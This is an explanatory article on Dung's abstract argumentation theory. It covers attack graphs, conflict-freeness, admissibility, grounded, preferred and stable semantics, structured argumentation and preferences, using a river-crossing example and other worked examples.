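# Dung's Abstract Argumentation: Which Conflicting Arguments Can Be Accepted Together

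## Arguments, attacks and the question Dung's model answers

Abstract argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence and logic that studies how to reason with conflicting arguments. It represents a dispute as a directed graph, in which each argument is a point and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first counts against the second. The question is which arguments a reasoner can accept together. The answer depends only on the arrows, so the same method works for a contract dispute and a disagreement between doctors.

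Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist at the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand, developed the theory. He first published it in an eight-page conference paper, *On the Acceptability of Arguments and Its Fundamental Role in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1993). The full account, Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), added material on games with several players and on the stable marriage problem. The journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which published the longer version, gave it a Classic Paper Award in 2018.

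Both papers grew out of research on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. In deductive logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. People who hear that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety can fly, and take it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logic programming, which writes programs as logical rules, had a similar device called negation as failure, which treats "not P" as true whenever the program fails to derive P. According to Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, a main inspiration for Dung was the idea that a derivation of P attacks every derivation that relies on "not P". Dung gives particular credit to Antonis Kakas, Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni, who had pointed out that Dung's own 1991 treatment of negation was already a theory of argumentation.

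Formal models of argument existed before Dung's. The philosopher John Pollock published one in 1987, with detailed rules for how premises support conclusions and how one argument can undermine another. According to Prakken, all the early work of this kind specified what arguments consist of. Dung left that open and took "argument" and "attack" as the only basic notions.

### The last word

The 1995 paper starts from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and tries to give a scientific account of it. Dung illustrates the saying with an argument between two people from warring countries about which government is blocking negotiations. The first says that talks are impossible because the second's government does not recognise the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the second's government a terrorist government.

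Both speakers rely on a commonsense rule that whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it, unless the action was justified. The first speaker uses the rule to blame the second government, and the second speaker uses it to blame the first. Neither can win at that point, because any objection to the other's argument would also apply to their own. The first speaker then breaks the tie by accusing the second government of terrorism. If the charge stands, the first government had good reason to withhold recognition, so the rule no longer makes it responsible. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins.

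The first speaker's two arguments are f₁ and f₂, and the second speaker's reply is s₁. The arguments f₁ and s₁ attack each other, and f₂ attacks s₁. No argument attacks f₂, so a reasoner can accept it. Accepting f₂ rules out s₁, the only argument that attacks f₁, so f₁ is acceptable too. The accepted set is {f₁, f₂}.

"Having the last word" means having an argument that no acceptable argument attacks, regardless of when it was made. The verdict can change when someone adds an argument. Suppose the second speaker adds s₂, that the terrorism charge is false, and the first speaker has no answer. Then s₂ defeats f₂, and f₁ and s₁ return to their original standoff, so neither speaker wins.

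### Frameworks, and what they leave out

An *argumentation framework* is a pair AF = (Ar, att), where Ar is a set of arguments and att ⊆ Ar × Ar is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. If (x, y) belongs to att, x *attacks* y, written x → y. In the negotiation example before s₂ arrives, Ar = {f₁, f₂, s₁} and att = {(f₁, s₁), (s₁, f₁), (f₂, s₁)}. The definition allows any pattern of attacks, so they can be one-way or mutual, they can form a cycle, and an argument can attack itself.

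Such a pair leaves out three things about real arguments, the first of which is their content. Dung treats an argument as an abstract entity whose role depends only on its relations to other arguments. In *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin (2011) make this a formal requirement called the language independence principle. If the attacks in two frameworks match one for one, the verdicts must match too. They know of no proposal in the literature that violates this principle.

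The graph also doesn't show how strong an attack is, so strong and weak objections get the same kind of arrow. A modeller who thinks an objection is too weak to count can only leave out its arrow. Dung expected some attacks to be more "deadly" than others and said that more work was needed. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) describes this coarseness as a long-recognised drawback, since the theory distinguishes essentially three levels of status for arguments. Other researchers have added weights to attacks or probabilities to arguments.

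In the framework, it also makes no difference whether an expert or a passer-by put an argument forward, or how many people repeat it. If ten copies of an argument are all open to the same successful objection, all ten are rejected.

These omissions make the theory widely applicable but also limit what it can do. Baroni and colleagues divide argumentation into three steps: building the arguments and attacks from the available information, deciding which arguments to accept, and working out which conclusions follow. Dung's model covers only the second step, so it cannot show whether the attacks were identified correctly in the first.

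### A bridge, a ferry and a withdrawn notice

As a running example, suppose a traveller has to cross a river once and asks three agents, which could be people or computer programs, for advice. Agent 1 recommends the bridge. Agent 2 recommends the ferry and mentions a notice closing the bridge. Agent 3 answers that the notice no longer applies.

| Argument | Put forward by | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
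| a | Agent 3 | The notice about the bridge is no longer in force. | b |
| b | Agent 2 | The bridge is closed, according to a notice. | c |
| c | Agent 1 | Take the bridge, because it is shorter. | d |
| d | Agent 2 | Take the ferry, because it is cheaper. | c |

In symbols, Ar = {a, b, c, d} and the attacks are a → b, b → c, c → d and d → c. The arguments c and d attack each other because the traveller can cross only one way. The negotiation after the second speaker's extra reply has the same graph, with s₂, f₂, s₁ and f₁ in place of a, b, c and d. By the language independence principle, the right verdict on the river crossing is therefore also the right verdict on the quarrel between governments.

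Four arguments have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, from the empty set to all four, and the traveller needs a way to choose among them.

The traveller cannot sensibly accept every argument, even though each may look fine by itself. That would mean taking both the bridge and the ferry, and relying on a notice while holding that it no longer applies. Baroni, Toni and Verheij (2020) illustrate the problem in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later* with a debate about two drugs. One argument favours the newer drug because of a clinical trial, and another objects that the trial rests on too little evidence. A doctor could reasonably accept either argument but could hardly accept both. Dung's theory excludes such combinations by requiring that a set of accepted arguments be conflict-free, meaning that no member attacks itself or another member.

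Accepting nothing avoids every contradiction, but it is a poor answer. No one has objected to argument a, so the traveller has no reason to set it aside. Baroni and colleagues call it "excessively cautious" to leave everything undecided when some argument is not attacked.

Abstaining can be reasonable, though. In a standard example called the Nixon diamond, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other concludes that he was not because he was a Republican. The two arguments attack each other, and no other argument affects them. In *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, Caminada (2008) counts three reasonable positions: accept the first argument, accept the second, or take no position on either. In the river example, abstaining on every argument is ruled out because nothing attacks argument a.

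Several of the other sets are also free of internal conflict, but some are better than others. The set {b, d} is agent 2's whole case, but it contains no answer to a, which attacks b. The sets {a, c} and {a, d} are better because they defend their members, meaning that they attack every attacker. In {a, c}, a answers the closure notice and c attacks d in return. In {a, d}, the ferry argument d attacks its only attacker, c. The set {a} also defends its member, but it commits the traveller only to the one undisputed point and leaves the route open.

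### Semantics, extensions and labellings

A *semantics* is a rule that assigns to every argumentation framework its acceptable sets of arguments. If σ is a semantics, then σ(AF) is a collection of subsets of Ar, each called an *extension*. For the river crossing, one semantics gives the single extension {a}, while another gives two, {a, c} and {a, d}. Both results are legitimate; they differ because the first semantics accepts as little as possible and the second as much as possible.

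A *labelling* presents the same information argument by argument. It gives every member of Ar exactly one of the labels *in* (accepted), *out* (rejected) or *undecided*. The labelling for an extension marks its members in, the arguments they attack out, and the rest undecided. This works only for conflict-free sets, since otherwise some argument would be both in and out.

| Extension | a | b | c | d |
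|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | in | out | undecided | undecided |
| {a, c} | in | out | in | out |
| {a, d} | in | out | out | in |

The first row shows why labels are useful. Both b and c are missing from the extension {a}, b because a refutes it and c because its conflict with d is unresolved. A list of accepted arguments doesn't show this difference.

When a semantics σ gives several extensions, the traveller can still reach a verdict on each argument in two simple ways. An argument x is *credulously accepted* under σ if it belongs to at least one extension (x ∈ E for some E in σ(AF)), and *skeptically accepted* if it belongs to every extension (x ∈ E for all E in σ(AF)). Under the semantics that gives {a, c} and {a, d}, a is skeptically accepted, c and d are only credulously accepted, and b is not accepted in either sense.

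Arguments c and d are both credulously accepted, but no extension contains both, so a traveller who acted on every credulously accepted argument would be back to taking both the bridge and the ferry. Skeptically accepted arguments never conflict, because every extension contains all of them. However, they may settle little. Here they show that the notice no longer counts, but not which route to take.

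If a semantics always gives exactly one extension, the two tests accept the same arguments. If it gives none, as one of Dung's semantics sometimes does, every argument passes the skeptical test because no extension excludes it. Baroni and colleagues therefore apply the definitions only where at least one extension exists. They also propose a finer grading based on the set of labels an argument receives across all labellings. This grading distinguishes an argument that is in under some labellings and undecided under the rest from one that is in under some and out under the rest. The two simpler tests treat these arguments alike.

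In his 1995 paper, Dung applies "credulous" and "skeptical" to whole semantics, according to how much each one commits a reasoner to, whereas later writers usually apply the words to single arguments.

### Accepting an argument and believing its conclusion

In his 1995 paper, Dung keeps acceptance close to belief. He writes that whether a rational agent believes a statement depends on whether the argument for it can withstand the counterarguments. The 2020 foreword by Baroni, Toni and Verheij, on which Dung commented, separates the two. In it, acceptability concerns what agents have to accept given the arguments and attacks they know of. A person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it, as children often do with their parents' decisions.

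The separation matters even for a reasoner who wants only the truth. Acceptance depends on which arguments have been presented, so a can be acceptable because nobody at the river knows that the notice went back up this morning. Likewise, a traveller who rejects b loses one reason to think the bridge is closed, but it may be closed for another reason that none of the three agents has mentioned.

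## Turning a dispute into a graph of arguments

The river crossing example came with a finished graph. In a real dispute, someone first has to decide what the arguments are and which ones attack which. Only then can a reasoner evaluate the graph and draw conclusions, and a mistake in building the graph carries through to them.

In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin take a small logic program with one fact, t, and five rules through all three stages. Each derivation is an argument, and it attacks any other argument that relies on the negation of its conclusion.

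| Argument | Derivation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| T | t is a fact | nothing |
| S | t, so s | nothing |
| Q | s and not r, so q | R |
| R | not q, so r | Q and P |
| P | not r, so p | P′ |
| P′ | s, t and not p, so p | itself |

Baroni and colleagues evaluate the arguments under stable semantics, where an extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Only {T, S, Q, P} qualifies, since Q attacks R and P attacks P′. The last stage turns these arguments back into the statements t, s, q and p. The stable model semantics, a standard way of interpreting logic programs, gives the same four statements, and Dung proved in 1995 that the two methods always agree.

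### What counts as one argument

Baroni, Toni and Verheij define an argument as a self-standing link between a claim and the reasons for it, which answers the question "Why?" A modeller still has to choose how to divide the reasons into arguments. At the river, agent 2 mentions a closure notice and a cheaper ferry, which the running example treats as two arguments, b and d. A modeller could just as easily combine them into one: "Take the ferry, because a notice closes the bridge and the ferry is cheaper."

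The merged argument and c attack each other, and a attacks the merged argument. Nothing attacks a, so a is in, the merged argument is out, and c is in because its only attacker is out. The traveller takes the bridge. The ferry's price hasn't changed, but it no longer counts because it was in the same argument as a refuted claim. Reasons that can stand alone should therefore go into separate arguments.

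An argument also stays in the graph after someone refutes it. Prakken (2025) explains in *Computational Argumentation* that new information never stops an argument from being an argument and only gives rise to counterarguments. Agent 3's news adds argument a, which attacks b, and b remains in the graph.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

John Pollock distinguished attacks on a conclusion from attacks on the step that leads to it. Prakken (2010), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, adds attacks on a premise.

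| Attack | Target | At the river | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | a conclusion | c and d | mutual, if both conclusions are open to doubt |
| Undercutting | the step from reasons to conclusion | a on b | one-way |
| Undermining | a premise | b on c | one-way, if nothing supports the premise |

Arguments c and d recommend incompatible routes, so each counts against the other. Argument a counts against b, but b does not count against a. Argument a does not claim that the bridge is open, only that the notice fails to show it is closed, and nothing in b bears on whether the notice is still valid. In Pollock's example, an object looks red. A report that it looks blue rebuts the conclusion that it is red. Pointing out that a red lamp is shining on it only undercuts that conclusion, because the object may still be red. *An Introduction to Computational Argumentation Semantics (3/5)*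 (Vesic and Doder, 2024) gives an unreliable source as another one-way case.

The attack of b on c is an undermining attack if c assumes that the bridge is open. Argument c contains no evidence for that premise, so it contains no reply to the attack.

The type of an attack depends on how much of the opposing argument has been stated. In an example from *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2014), a speaker claims that John was in London one morning because he was in Holland Park, which is in London. A witness, Jan, says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. This undermines the premise that John was in Holland Park. If the speaker adds "I saw John in the park", that premise becomes a conclusion with its own support, and Jan's testimony now rebuts it. Jan then turns out to be a friend of John, whom the police suspect of a robbery in the park.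 This gives Jan a reason to lie, which undercuts the inference from his testimony to the claim that he met John in Amsterdam.

Drawing arrows by these definitions can give unexpected results. One of Vesic and Doder's exercises includes three arguments about a driver named Louis. The first is that Louis braked, so the car slowed down. The second is that he pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, so he did not brake. The third is the same as the second, but with the clutch in place of the accelerator. The second and third both undermine the first. There is no arrow between those two, although they look like rival accounts of what Louis did, because neither conclusion contradicts any part of the other argument. A reasoner may therefore accept both.

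### Deriving the arrows from rules

Structured argumentation uses definitions to generate arguments and attacks from premises and rules that the modeller supplies, so the modeller doesn't have to draw them case by case. Two well-known examples are ASPIC+, which grew out of a 2004–2007 European research project, and assumption-based argumentation.

In ASPIC+, *strict* rules (written →) hold without exception and *defeasible* rules (written ⇒) hold only usually. Premises are either axioms, which are beyond attack, or ordinary premises, which are not. An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules, and every part of the tree that ends in a conclusion is an argument too, called a *subargument*. The river crossing needs four axioms (withdrawn, notice, shorter and cheaper) and four defeasible rules:

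- r₁: withdrawn ⇒ r₂ does not apply
- r₂: notice ⇒ r₃ does not apply
- r₃: shorter ⇒ bridge
- r₄: cheaper ⇒ not bridge

Applying the rules in this order gives a, b, c and d. Argument a undercuts b, b undercuts c, and c and d rebut each other. The result is the familiar graph plus four isolated points, because each axiom is itself an argument.

This version treats b as an undercutter so that a mere presumption cannot defend itself against an official notice. If "the bridge is open" were an ordinary premise of c, and b concluded by a defeasible rule that the bridge is closed, the premise alone would count as an argument and would rebut b. The modeller could also prevent this by ranking the notice above the presumption, since ASPIC+ lets preferences cancel rebutting and undermining attacks, though never undercutting ones.

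Assumption-based argumentation, which Toni (2014) introduces in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, has one kind of rule and one kind of attack. The modeller marks some statements as assumptions and names a contrary for each. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other uses.

| Argument | Assumptions it uses | Their contraries |
|---|---|---|
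| a: the notice has lapsed | none | none |
| b: the bridge is closed | the notice is in force | the notice has lapsed |
| c: take the bridge | the bridge is open; the traveller is not taking the ferry | the bridge is closed; take the ferry |
| d: take the ferry | the traveller is not taking the bridge | take the bridge |

The same four arrows follow. Nothing can attack a, because it has no assumptions. The presumption that the bridge is open also causes no trouble, because contraries need not be mutual, and here "closed" defeats "open" but not the reverse.

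According to the survey *Joint Attacks and Accrual in Argumentation Frameworks*, a modeller can cleanly extract a Dung graph from ASPIC+ but not from Defeasible Logic Programming (DeLP), another well-known rule-based system.

### A missing arrow

Undercutting attacks are easy to miss. Argument a is about a notice and b is about a bridge, so a person looking only for contradictory conclusions, or a language model extracting the graph from a transcript, could leave out the attack a → b.

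Without that arrow, nothing attacks b, so b is accepted and c is rejected. Since c was the only attacker of d, d is accepted too. The grounded extension, which starts from the unattacked arguments and adds whatever they defend, grows from {a} to {a, b, d}. The ferry is now accepted over the bridge, when the two should have tied. The traveller also accepts both that the notice has lapsed and that the bridge is closed because of the notice. The mistake can't be detected from the graph alone, since {a, b, d} is conflict-free and defends all its members.

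Other omissions do no harm. Baroni, Toni and Verheij draw a debate with four arguments. The first is for a vegetarian diet because it is healthier, and the second is against it because of specific health problems. The third is that people should not eat animals because animals have rights, and the fourth is that animals do not have rights. The first two attack each other, as do the last two, and the third attacks the second. The graph omits the second's attack on the third, which the definition of rebuttal requires because their conclusions contradict each other. With that attack added, the stable extensions are still the first and third arguments together, the first and fourth, and the second and fourth.

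### Married John

Deriving the arrows from rules does not guarantee a sensible result either. *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) shows this with an example about a man called John. The example has two strict rules: a married man has a wife, and a bachelor does not. It also has two defeasible rules: a man who seems to wear a wedding ring is usually married, and a man who often stays out late with friends is usually a bachelor.

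- A₁: John wears something that looks like a wedding ring.
- A₂: John often stays out late with his friends.
- A₃: A₁, so John is married.
- A₄: A₂, so John is a bachelor.
- A₅: A₃, so John has a wife.
- A₆: A₄, so John has no wife.

In the original ASPIC system, A₅ and A₆ rebut each other and there are no other attacks, so the grounded extension is {A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄}. This set is conflict-free, yet its conclusions include both that John is married and that he is a bachelor. A₃ and A₄ do not attack each other because "married" and "bachelor" are not literal negations of each other and conflict only through the strict rules.

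Caminada and Amgoud found the same result in Donald Nute's defeasible logic. Two other systems handled the John example correctly by widening the definition of conflict, but they found harder cases for both. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor's system extends each argument with strict rules before comparing conclusions. It fails if x and y are both likely, z is certain, and x and y together strictly imply "not z", because neither x nor y alone leads to a contradiction. Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari's system checks whether two conclusions together lead to a contradiction. It handles that case but fails when the contradiction needs four conclusions.

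Caminada and Amgoud set out three *rationality postulates* instead of patching the definition again. Each postulate must hold for the conclusions of every extension and for the overall output, which is the set of conclusions that every extension supports.

- **Direct consistency:** the conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- **Closure:** if the conclusions include all the conditions of a strict rule, they also include its result.
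- **Indirect consistency:** applying the strict rules to the conclusions never produces a contradiction.

A system that satisfies closure and direct consistency also satisfies indirect consistency. The verdict on John is directly consistent but violates closure and indirect consistency. A user who takes "married" and "bachelor" from the system and applies the strict rules to them reaches a contradiction.

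One repair is *transposition*, which adds the reversed form of every strict rule. For example, the rule that a married man always has a wife gives the rule that a man without a wife is not married. This yields two more arguments. A₇ extends A₅ to conclude that John is not a bachelor, and A₈ extends A₆ to conclude that he is not married. A₇ attacks A₄, and A₈ attacks A₃. The grounded extension shrinks to {A₁, A₂}, which leaves John's marital status open.

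That is enough for grounded semantics but not for preferred semantics, whose extensions are the largest conflict-free sets that defend their members. In the original system A₄ can attack A₇ in return, and A₃ can attack A₈, so {A₃, A₄} defends itself and John is still a married bachelor in one of the preferred extensions. The second repair, *restricted rebut*, allows rebuttals only of conclusions that come directly from a defeasible rule. The last step of A₇ is strict, so A₄ can no longer attack it. With both repairs, John is a husband in one preferred extension and a bachelor in the other. Caminada and Amgoud proved that the combination satisfies all three postulates under grounded, complete and preferred semantics. ASPIC+ adopts both repairs.

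Restricted rebut needs transposition to work. Without it, the original six-argument example would have no arrows, and a reasoner would accept both that John has a wife and that he has none.

Both repairs have problems. In *Rationality Postulates*, Caminada describes a conversation in which one person says that Bob will attend two conferences because both accepted his papers. Mary reasonably objects that his budget covers only one trip. Under restricted rebut, however, she has to argue that Bob will miss one particular conference, and she doesn't know which. Allowing unrestricted rebuttals again would fix this, but the postulates would then be guaranteed to hold only under grounded semantics.

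Adding too many strict rules also causes trouble. If the strict rules include all of classical logic, in which a contradiction implies everything, then two people's conflicting claims about whether a cup of coffee contains sugar can be combined into an argument against tomorrow's weather forecast. Under grounded semantics, the reasoner then no longer accepts the forecast. Transposition adds far fewer rules and avoids this problem.

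### Conflicts among three arguments

Any two of Bob's two trips and his budget are compatible, but all three together are not. Caminada gives a simpler case in which John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a two-seat tandem. Let j, m and s be the arguments for giving each of them a place. If there are no arrows between these arguments, a reasoner accepts all three, though the tandem seats only two. An arrow between any two would rule out a pair who could ride together. No graph on these three arguments gives the right answer, because conflict-freeness in Dung's model depends only on pairs of arguments.

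Adding arguments can solve the problem. A strict rule that the tandem holds only two riders gives three new arguments, such as "Mary and Suzy are riding, so John is not", each of which attacks one of the original arguments. With restricted rebut, exactly two people ride in each preferred extension. With unrestricted rebut, the original arguments j, m and s can attack the new ones in return, and there is one further extension in which all three people ride. Caminada and Vesic show that adding arguments also works at the abstract level, without reference to rules.

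The other solution is to change the graph so that a set of arguments can attack a single argument, as Nielsen and Parsons do in *A generalization of Dung's Abstract Framework for Argumentation*. The attack relation becomes a subset of (𝒫(Ar) ∖ {∅}) × Ar, where 𝒫(Ar) is the set of all subsets of Ar. For the tandem, {m, s} attacks j, {j, s} attacks m, and {j, m} attacks s. A set is conflict-free if no subset of it attacks one of its members, so any two riders form a conflict-free set, but all three together do not. To defend an argument against an attacking set, it is enough to attack one member of that set. For example, {j, m} defends j against {m, s} by attacking s. All three pairs are stable extensions.

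Nielsen and Parsons objected to combining joint attackers into one new argument. In their example, Joe's dislike of Jack and a nail in Jack's table together suggest that Joe hammered it in, though neither does alone. If a modeller adds the conjunction as a separate argument, another argument might defeat the claim that Joe dislikes Jack but leave the conjunction undefeated. In their framework, defeating either part stops the joint attack.

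They also argue that there is no need for attacks *on* sets. If an argument rules out every member of a set, it can attack each member separately. If it rules out only the whole combination, it can join all but one of the members in attacking the remaining member. Their framework reduces to Dung's when every attacking set has one member, and it has a counterpart to each result in Dung's 1995 paper.

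### Separating attack from dependence

When A₇ attacks A₄, it also attacks A₆ and A₈, because both contain A₄. Likewise, A₈ attacks A₃, A₅ and A₇. A plain graph of the repaired example therefore has six arrows for two points of disagreement, and it doesn't show which arrows are the original ones.

In *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks*, Liao (2026) proposes recording direct attacks separately from subargument relations. A subargument framework is a triple (A, D, Sub), where A is the set of arguments, D contains only direct attacks, and Sub records which arguments are immediate parts of which others. The example then has two direct attacks, A₇ on A₄ and A₈ on A₃, and two chains of dependence, A₁–A₃–A₅–A₇ and A₂–A₄–A₆–A₈. An argument is defended only if every attack on any of its parts meets a counterattack.

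Liao proves that converting the framework into an ordinary Dung graph, by drawing an arrow to every argument that contains a direct target, leaves the complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions unchanged. The original framework makes these extensions easier to explain and update. In the ordinary graph, for instance, {A₇} is admissible because it is conflict-free and defends its member, even though it includes the claim that John is not a bachelor without the claim that he is married, on which the first claim rests. Liao's definition also requires an admissible set to contain all the parts of its arguments.

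Suppose a friend reports that John's ring is a family heirloom, which undercuts A₃. A subargument framework represents this attack with one arrow, but the plain graph requires three, to A₃, A₅ and A₇. A modeller who draws only the arrow to A₃ gets a preferred extension in which John has a wife, even though the only argument that he is married is out.

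## Why accepting an argument excludes what it attacks

In Dung's theory, a reasoner can never accept an argument together with one that it attacks. This is the *exclusion principle*. The traveller therefore can't accept both that the notice has lapsed and that it closes the bridge, unless the modeller leaves out the arrow from a to b.

In *Weighted argument systems*, Dunne, Hunter and colleagues (2010) explain that an attack x → y is intended to mean that a person who accepts x should not accept y, because accepting both would be inconsistent. Formally, a set of arguments S ⊆ Ar is *conflict-free* if it contains no arguments x and y with x → y. Equivalently, S ∩ S⁺ = ∅, where S⁺ is the set of all arguments that members of S attack.

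In the river example, the attacks a → b, b → c, c → d and d → c rule out the pairs {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. Every set of three or four arguments contains at least one of these pairs, so only eight of the sixteen subsets are conflict-free: ∅, {a}, {b}, {c}, {d}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}.

### Direction

Even if argument a attacks b and b does not attack a, the conflict-free condition forbids accepting both, so accepting b rules out a just as accepting a rules out b.

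Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, explain why by separating two roles of an attack. The first is to indicate that the information in two arguments is incompatible, and the second is to indicate that one argument is a possible reply to the other. Only the second role has a direction. Argument b does not reply to a, but a person who relies on the notice to show that the bridge is closed cannot also hold that the notice shows nothing.

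The direction of an attack does affect the labels. If the traveller accepts only a, then a is in and b is out, since an accepted argument attacks it. If the traveller accepts only b, then b is in and c is out, but a is merely undecided. The traveller can't accept a alongside b, but no accepted argument attacks a. Van der Torre and Vesic (2017), in *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, mention a symmetric alternative that would also label an argument out if it attacks an accepted one. Nobody seems to have explored it systematically.

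### Three strengths of exclusion

Conflict-freeness is the weakest of three conditions that a semantics can impose on the arguments a reasoner does not accept.

| Condition | Formal version | Effect at the river if a is in |
|---|---|---|
| Non-acceptance | If x is in and x → y, then y is not in. | b is out or undecided. |
| Rejection | If x is in and x → y, then y is out. | b is out. |
| Full coverage | If y is not in, some x with x → y is in. | b is out, and the traveller must choose between c and d. |

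Nearly all proposed semantics satisfy non-acceptance, including all fifteen that van der Torre and Vesic compare. Baroni and colleagues knew of no exceptions in 2011, but later work has produced a few.

The difference between rejecting an argument and leaving it undecided matters only in labellings. A traveller who accepts a but leaves b, c and d undecided has accepted no conflicting arguments, yet believes that the notice has lapsed while keeping an open mind about whether it closes the bridge. Baroni and colleagues count nineteen conflict-free labellings of the river graph but only eight conflict-free sets, because an argument attacked by an accepted one may be either out or undecided. The set {a, c} alone has four labellings.

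Grounded, complete, preferred and stable labellings all satisfy rejection. So does any labelling derived from an extension in the standard way, since that procedure labels everything the extension attacks *out*. A semantics that assigns labels directly can violate rejection. Van der Torre and Vesic construct one that labels an argument *in* if it has no attackers, *undecided* if it has exactly one, and *out* if it has more. In the river example, a is then *in*, b and d are *undecided*, and c is *out*. This violates rejection because a attacks b, but b is not *out*.

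Full coverage allows the reasoner to leave an argument out only if an accepted argument attacks it. Together with conflict-freeness, this means that S contains exactly the arguments that S does not attack, which is the definition of a stable extension. The sets {a, c} and {a, d} satisfy full coverage. The set {a} does not, because a attacks neither c nor d, and {b, d} does not, because neither b nor d attacks a. Of Dung's own semantics, only stable semantics requires full coverage.

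The *prudent* semantics, which Sylvie Coste-Marquis and others proposed in 2005, is stricter because it also excludes indirect attacks. An argument x indirectly attacks y if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from x to y, and no extension may contain both. The path a → b → c → d has three arrows, so a indirectly attacks d. This counts as a conflict because a defends c by attacking b, and c is the rival of d. But a, the lapse of a notice about the bridge, is compatible with d, the cheap ferry. Under the prudent version of preferred semantics, the extensions are {a, c} and {d}, so a traveller who takes the ferry has to give up a, which nobody disputes.

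### Why defence cannot replace exclusion

Dung's second rule requires an accepted set to attack every attacker of its members. This rule alone doesn't prevent a set from containing arguments that attack each other. The set {a, c, d} satisfies it, because nothing attacks a, a attacks b, which attacks c, and c and d each answer the other's attack by attacking back. A traveller who accepted this set would take both the bridge and the ferry.

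Six of the sixteen subsets defend all their members: ∅, {a}, {d}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {a, c, d}. Of these, only {a, c, d} contains a conflict. The sets {b}, {c} and {b, d} are conflict-free but leave a member undefended. Neither rule implies the other, so Dung requires both and calls a set that satisfies them admissible.

The rules do fit together, because defence never creates a conflict where there was none. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Dung proves that if S is conflict-free, then F(S) is conflict-free too:

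1. Suppose F(S) contains two arguments x and y with x → y.
2. S defends y, so some z in S attacks x.
3. S defends x, so some w in S attacks z.
4. Both w and z belong to S, and w → z. This contradicts the assumption that S is conflict-free.

The result applies only to F(S), and the union of S and F(S) can still contain a conflict. For example, {b} defends a, which has no attackers, and d, whose only attacker is c. So F({b}) = {a, d}, which is conflict-free, but adding b would create a conflict with a. An admissible set S doesn't have this problem because F(S) already contains all of S.

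Because of this proof, a reasoner can start from the empty set, which is conflict-free, and repeatedly replace the current set with the arguments it defends, without ever checking for conflicts. In the river example, this gives ∅, then {a}, and then {a} again.

### Why exclusion alone is too weak

A reasoner who dropped the defence rule and accepted as much as possible without conflict would end up with a *naive extension*, a conflict-free set that no larger conflict-free set contains. The river example has three: {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d}.

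The set {b, d} is a poor answer because it contains no reply to a. Counting it as an extension also means that no argument belongs to all three naive extensions, so the traveller can't accept any argument skeptically, not even a.

Naive semantics ignores the direction of attacks. Suppose the arrow between a and b were reversed, so that b attacked a. Nothing would then attack b, and accepting b would rule out a and c, making d acceptable. The accepted set should change to {b, d}, but the naive extensions stay the same. Baroni and colleagues call naive semantics "rather poor" for this reason.

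*Stage semantics* is meant to repair this without bringing back defence. The range of a set S is S ∪ S⁺, the arguments in S plus those they attack, and stage semantics selects the conflict-free sets whose range is not contained in a larger one. At the river, {a, c} and {a, d} cover all four arguments, while {b, d} misses a, so stage semantics gives the sensible result. It can do worse when x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks itself. The set {x} covers x and y, and {y} covers y and z. Neither range contains the other, so both sets are stage extensions. A reasoner may then accept y and leave out x, even though x attacks y and has no attackers, which Baroni and colleagues find hard to justify.

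### Arguments that attack themselves

The definition of conflict-freeness allows x and y to be the same argument, so an argument that attacks itself belongs to no conflict-free set and no reasoner can accept it. An everyday example is "You can't trust anything people say at this river, including this."

Such an argument can still prevent others from being accepted. Let e be that remark, which attacks a, b, c, d and itself. Only e attacks e, and no conflict-free set contains e, so no conflict-free set can defend anything against it. Adding e shrinks the grounded extension from {a} to ∅, makes the empty set the only preferred extension, and leaves no stable extension. The traveller can therefore no longer accept the news about the notice, which only e attacks.

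Stage semantics gives {a, c} and {a, d}, the same as if e were absent. That seems right if e is a throwaway remark, but less clearly right if e points to a real problem, such as evidence that someone has tampered with all the messages at the river, including the evidence itself. The graph is the same in both cases, so only the modeller can tell them apart.

### Preferences between arguments

Several researchers have let weak attacks fail. This loosens the exclusion principle, because a failed attack may no longer prevent the two arguments from being accepted together.

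The most common version adds a preference relation ≻ to the framework, where y ≻ x means that y is stronger than x. The difficult case is an attack x → y where y ≻ x, which Leila Amgoud and Srdjan Vesic call a *critical attack*. In the usual treatments, if x and y attack each other, only the stronger argument's attack succeeds. A traveller who prefers c to d because time matters more than money ends up with a → b → c → d and accepts {a, c}. Accepting c still excludes d, because c still attacks d.

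The treatments differ when the attack is one-way. Suppose the traveller ranks b above a because the road authority signed the notice and agent 3 is a stranger.

| Treatment of a → b when b ≻ a | Resulting arrows | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the attack | none | {a, b, d} |
| Reverse the attack | b → a | {b, d} |
| Keep the attack | a → b | {a, c}, {a, d} |
| Keep it and add the reverse | a → b and b → a | {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} |

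In *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe these as the four most widely used treatments. None of them affects a self-attack, because an argument cannot be preferred to itself (*The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View*, 2022).

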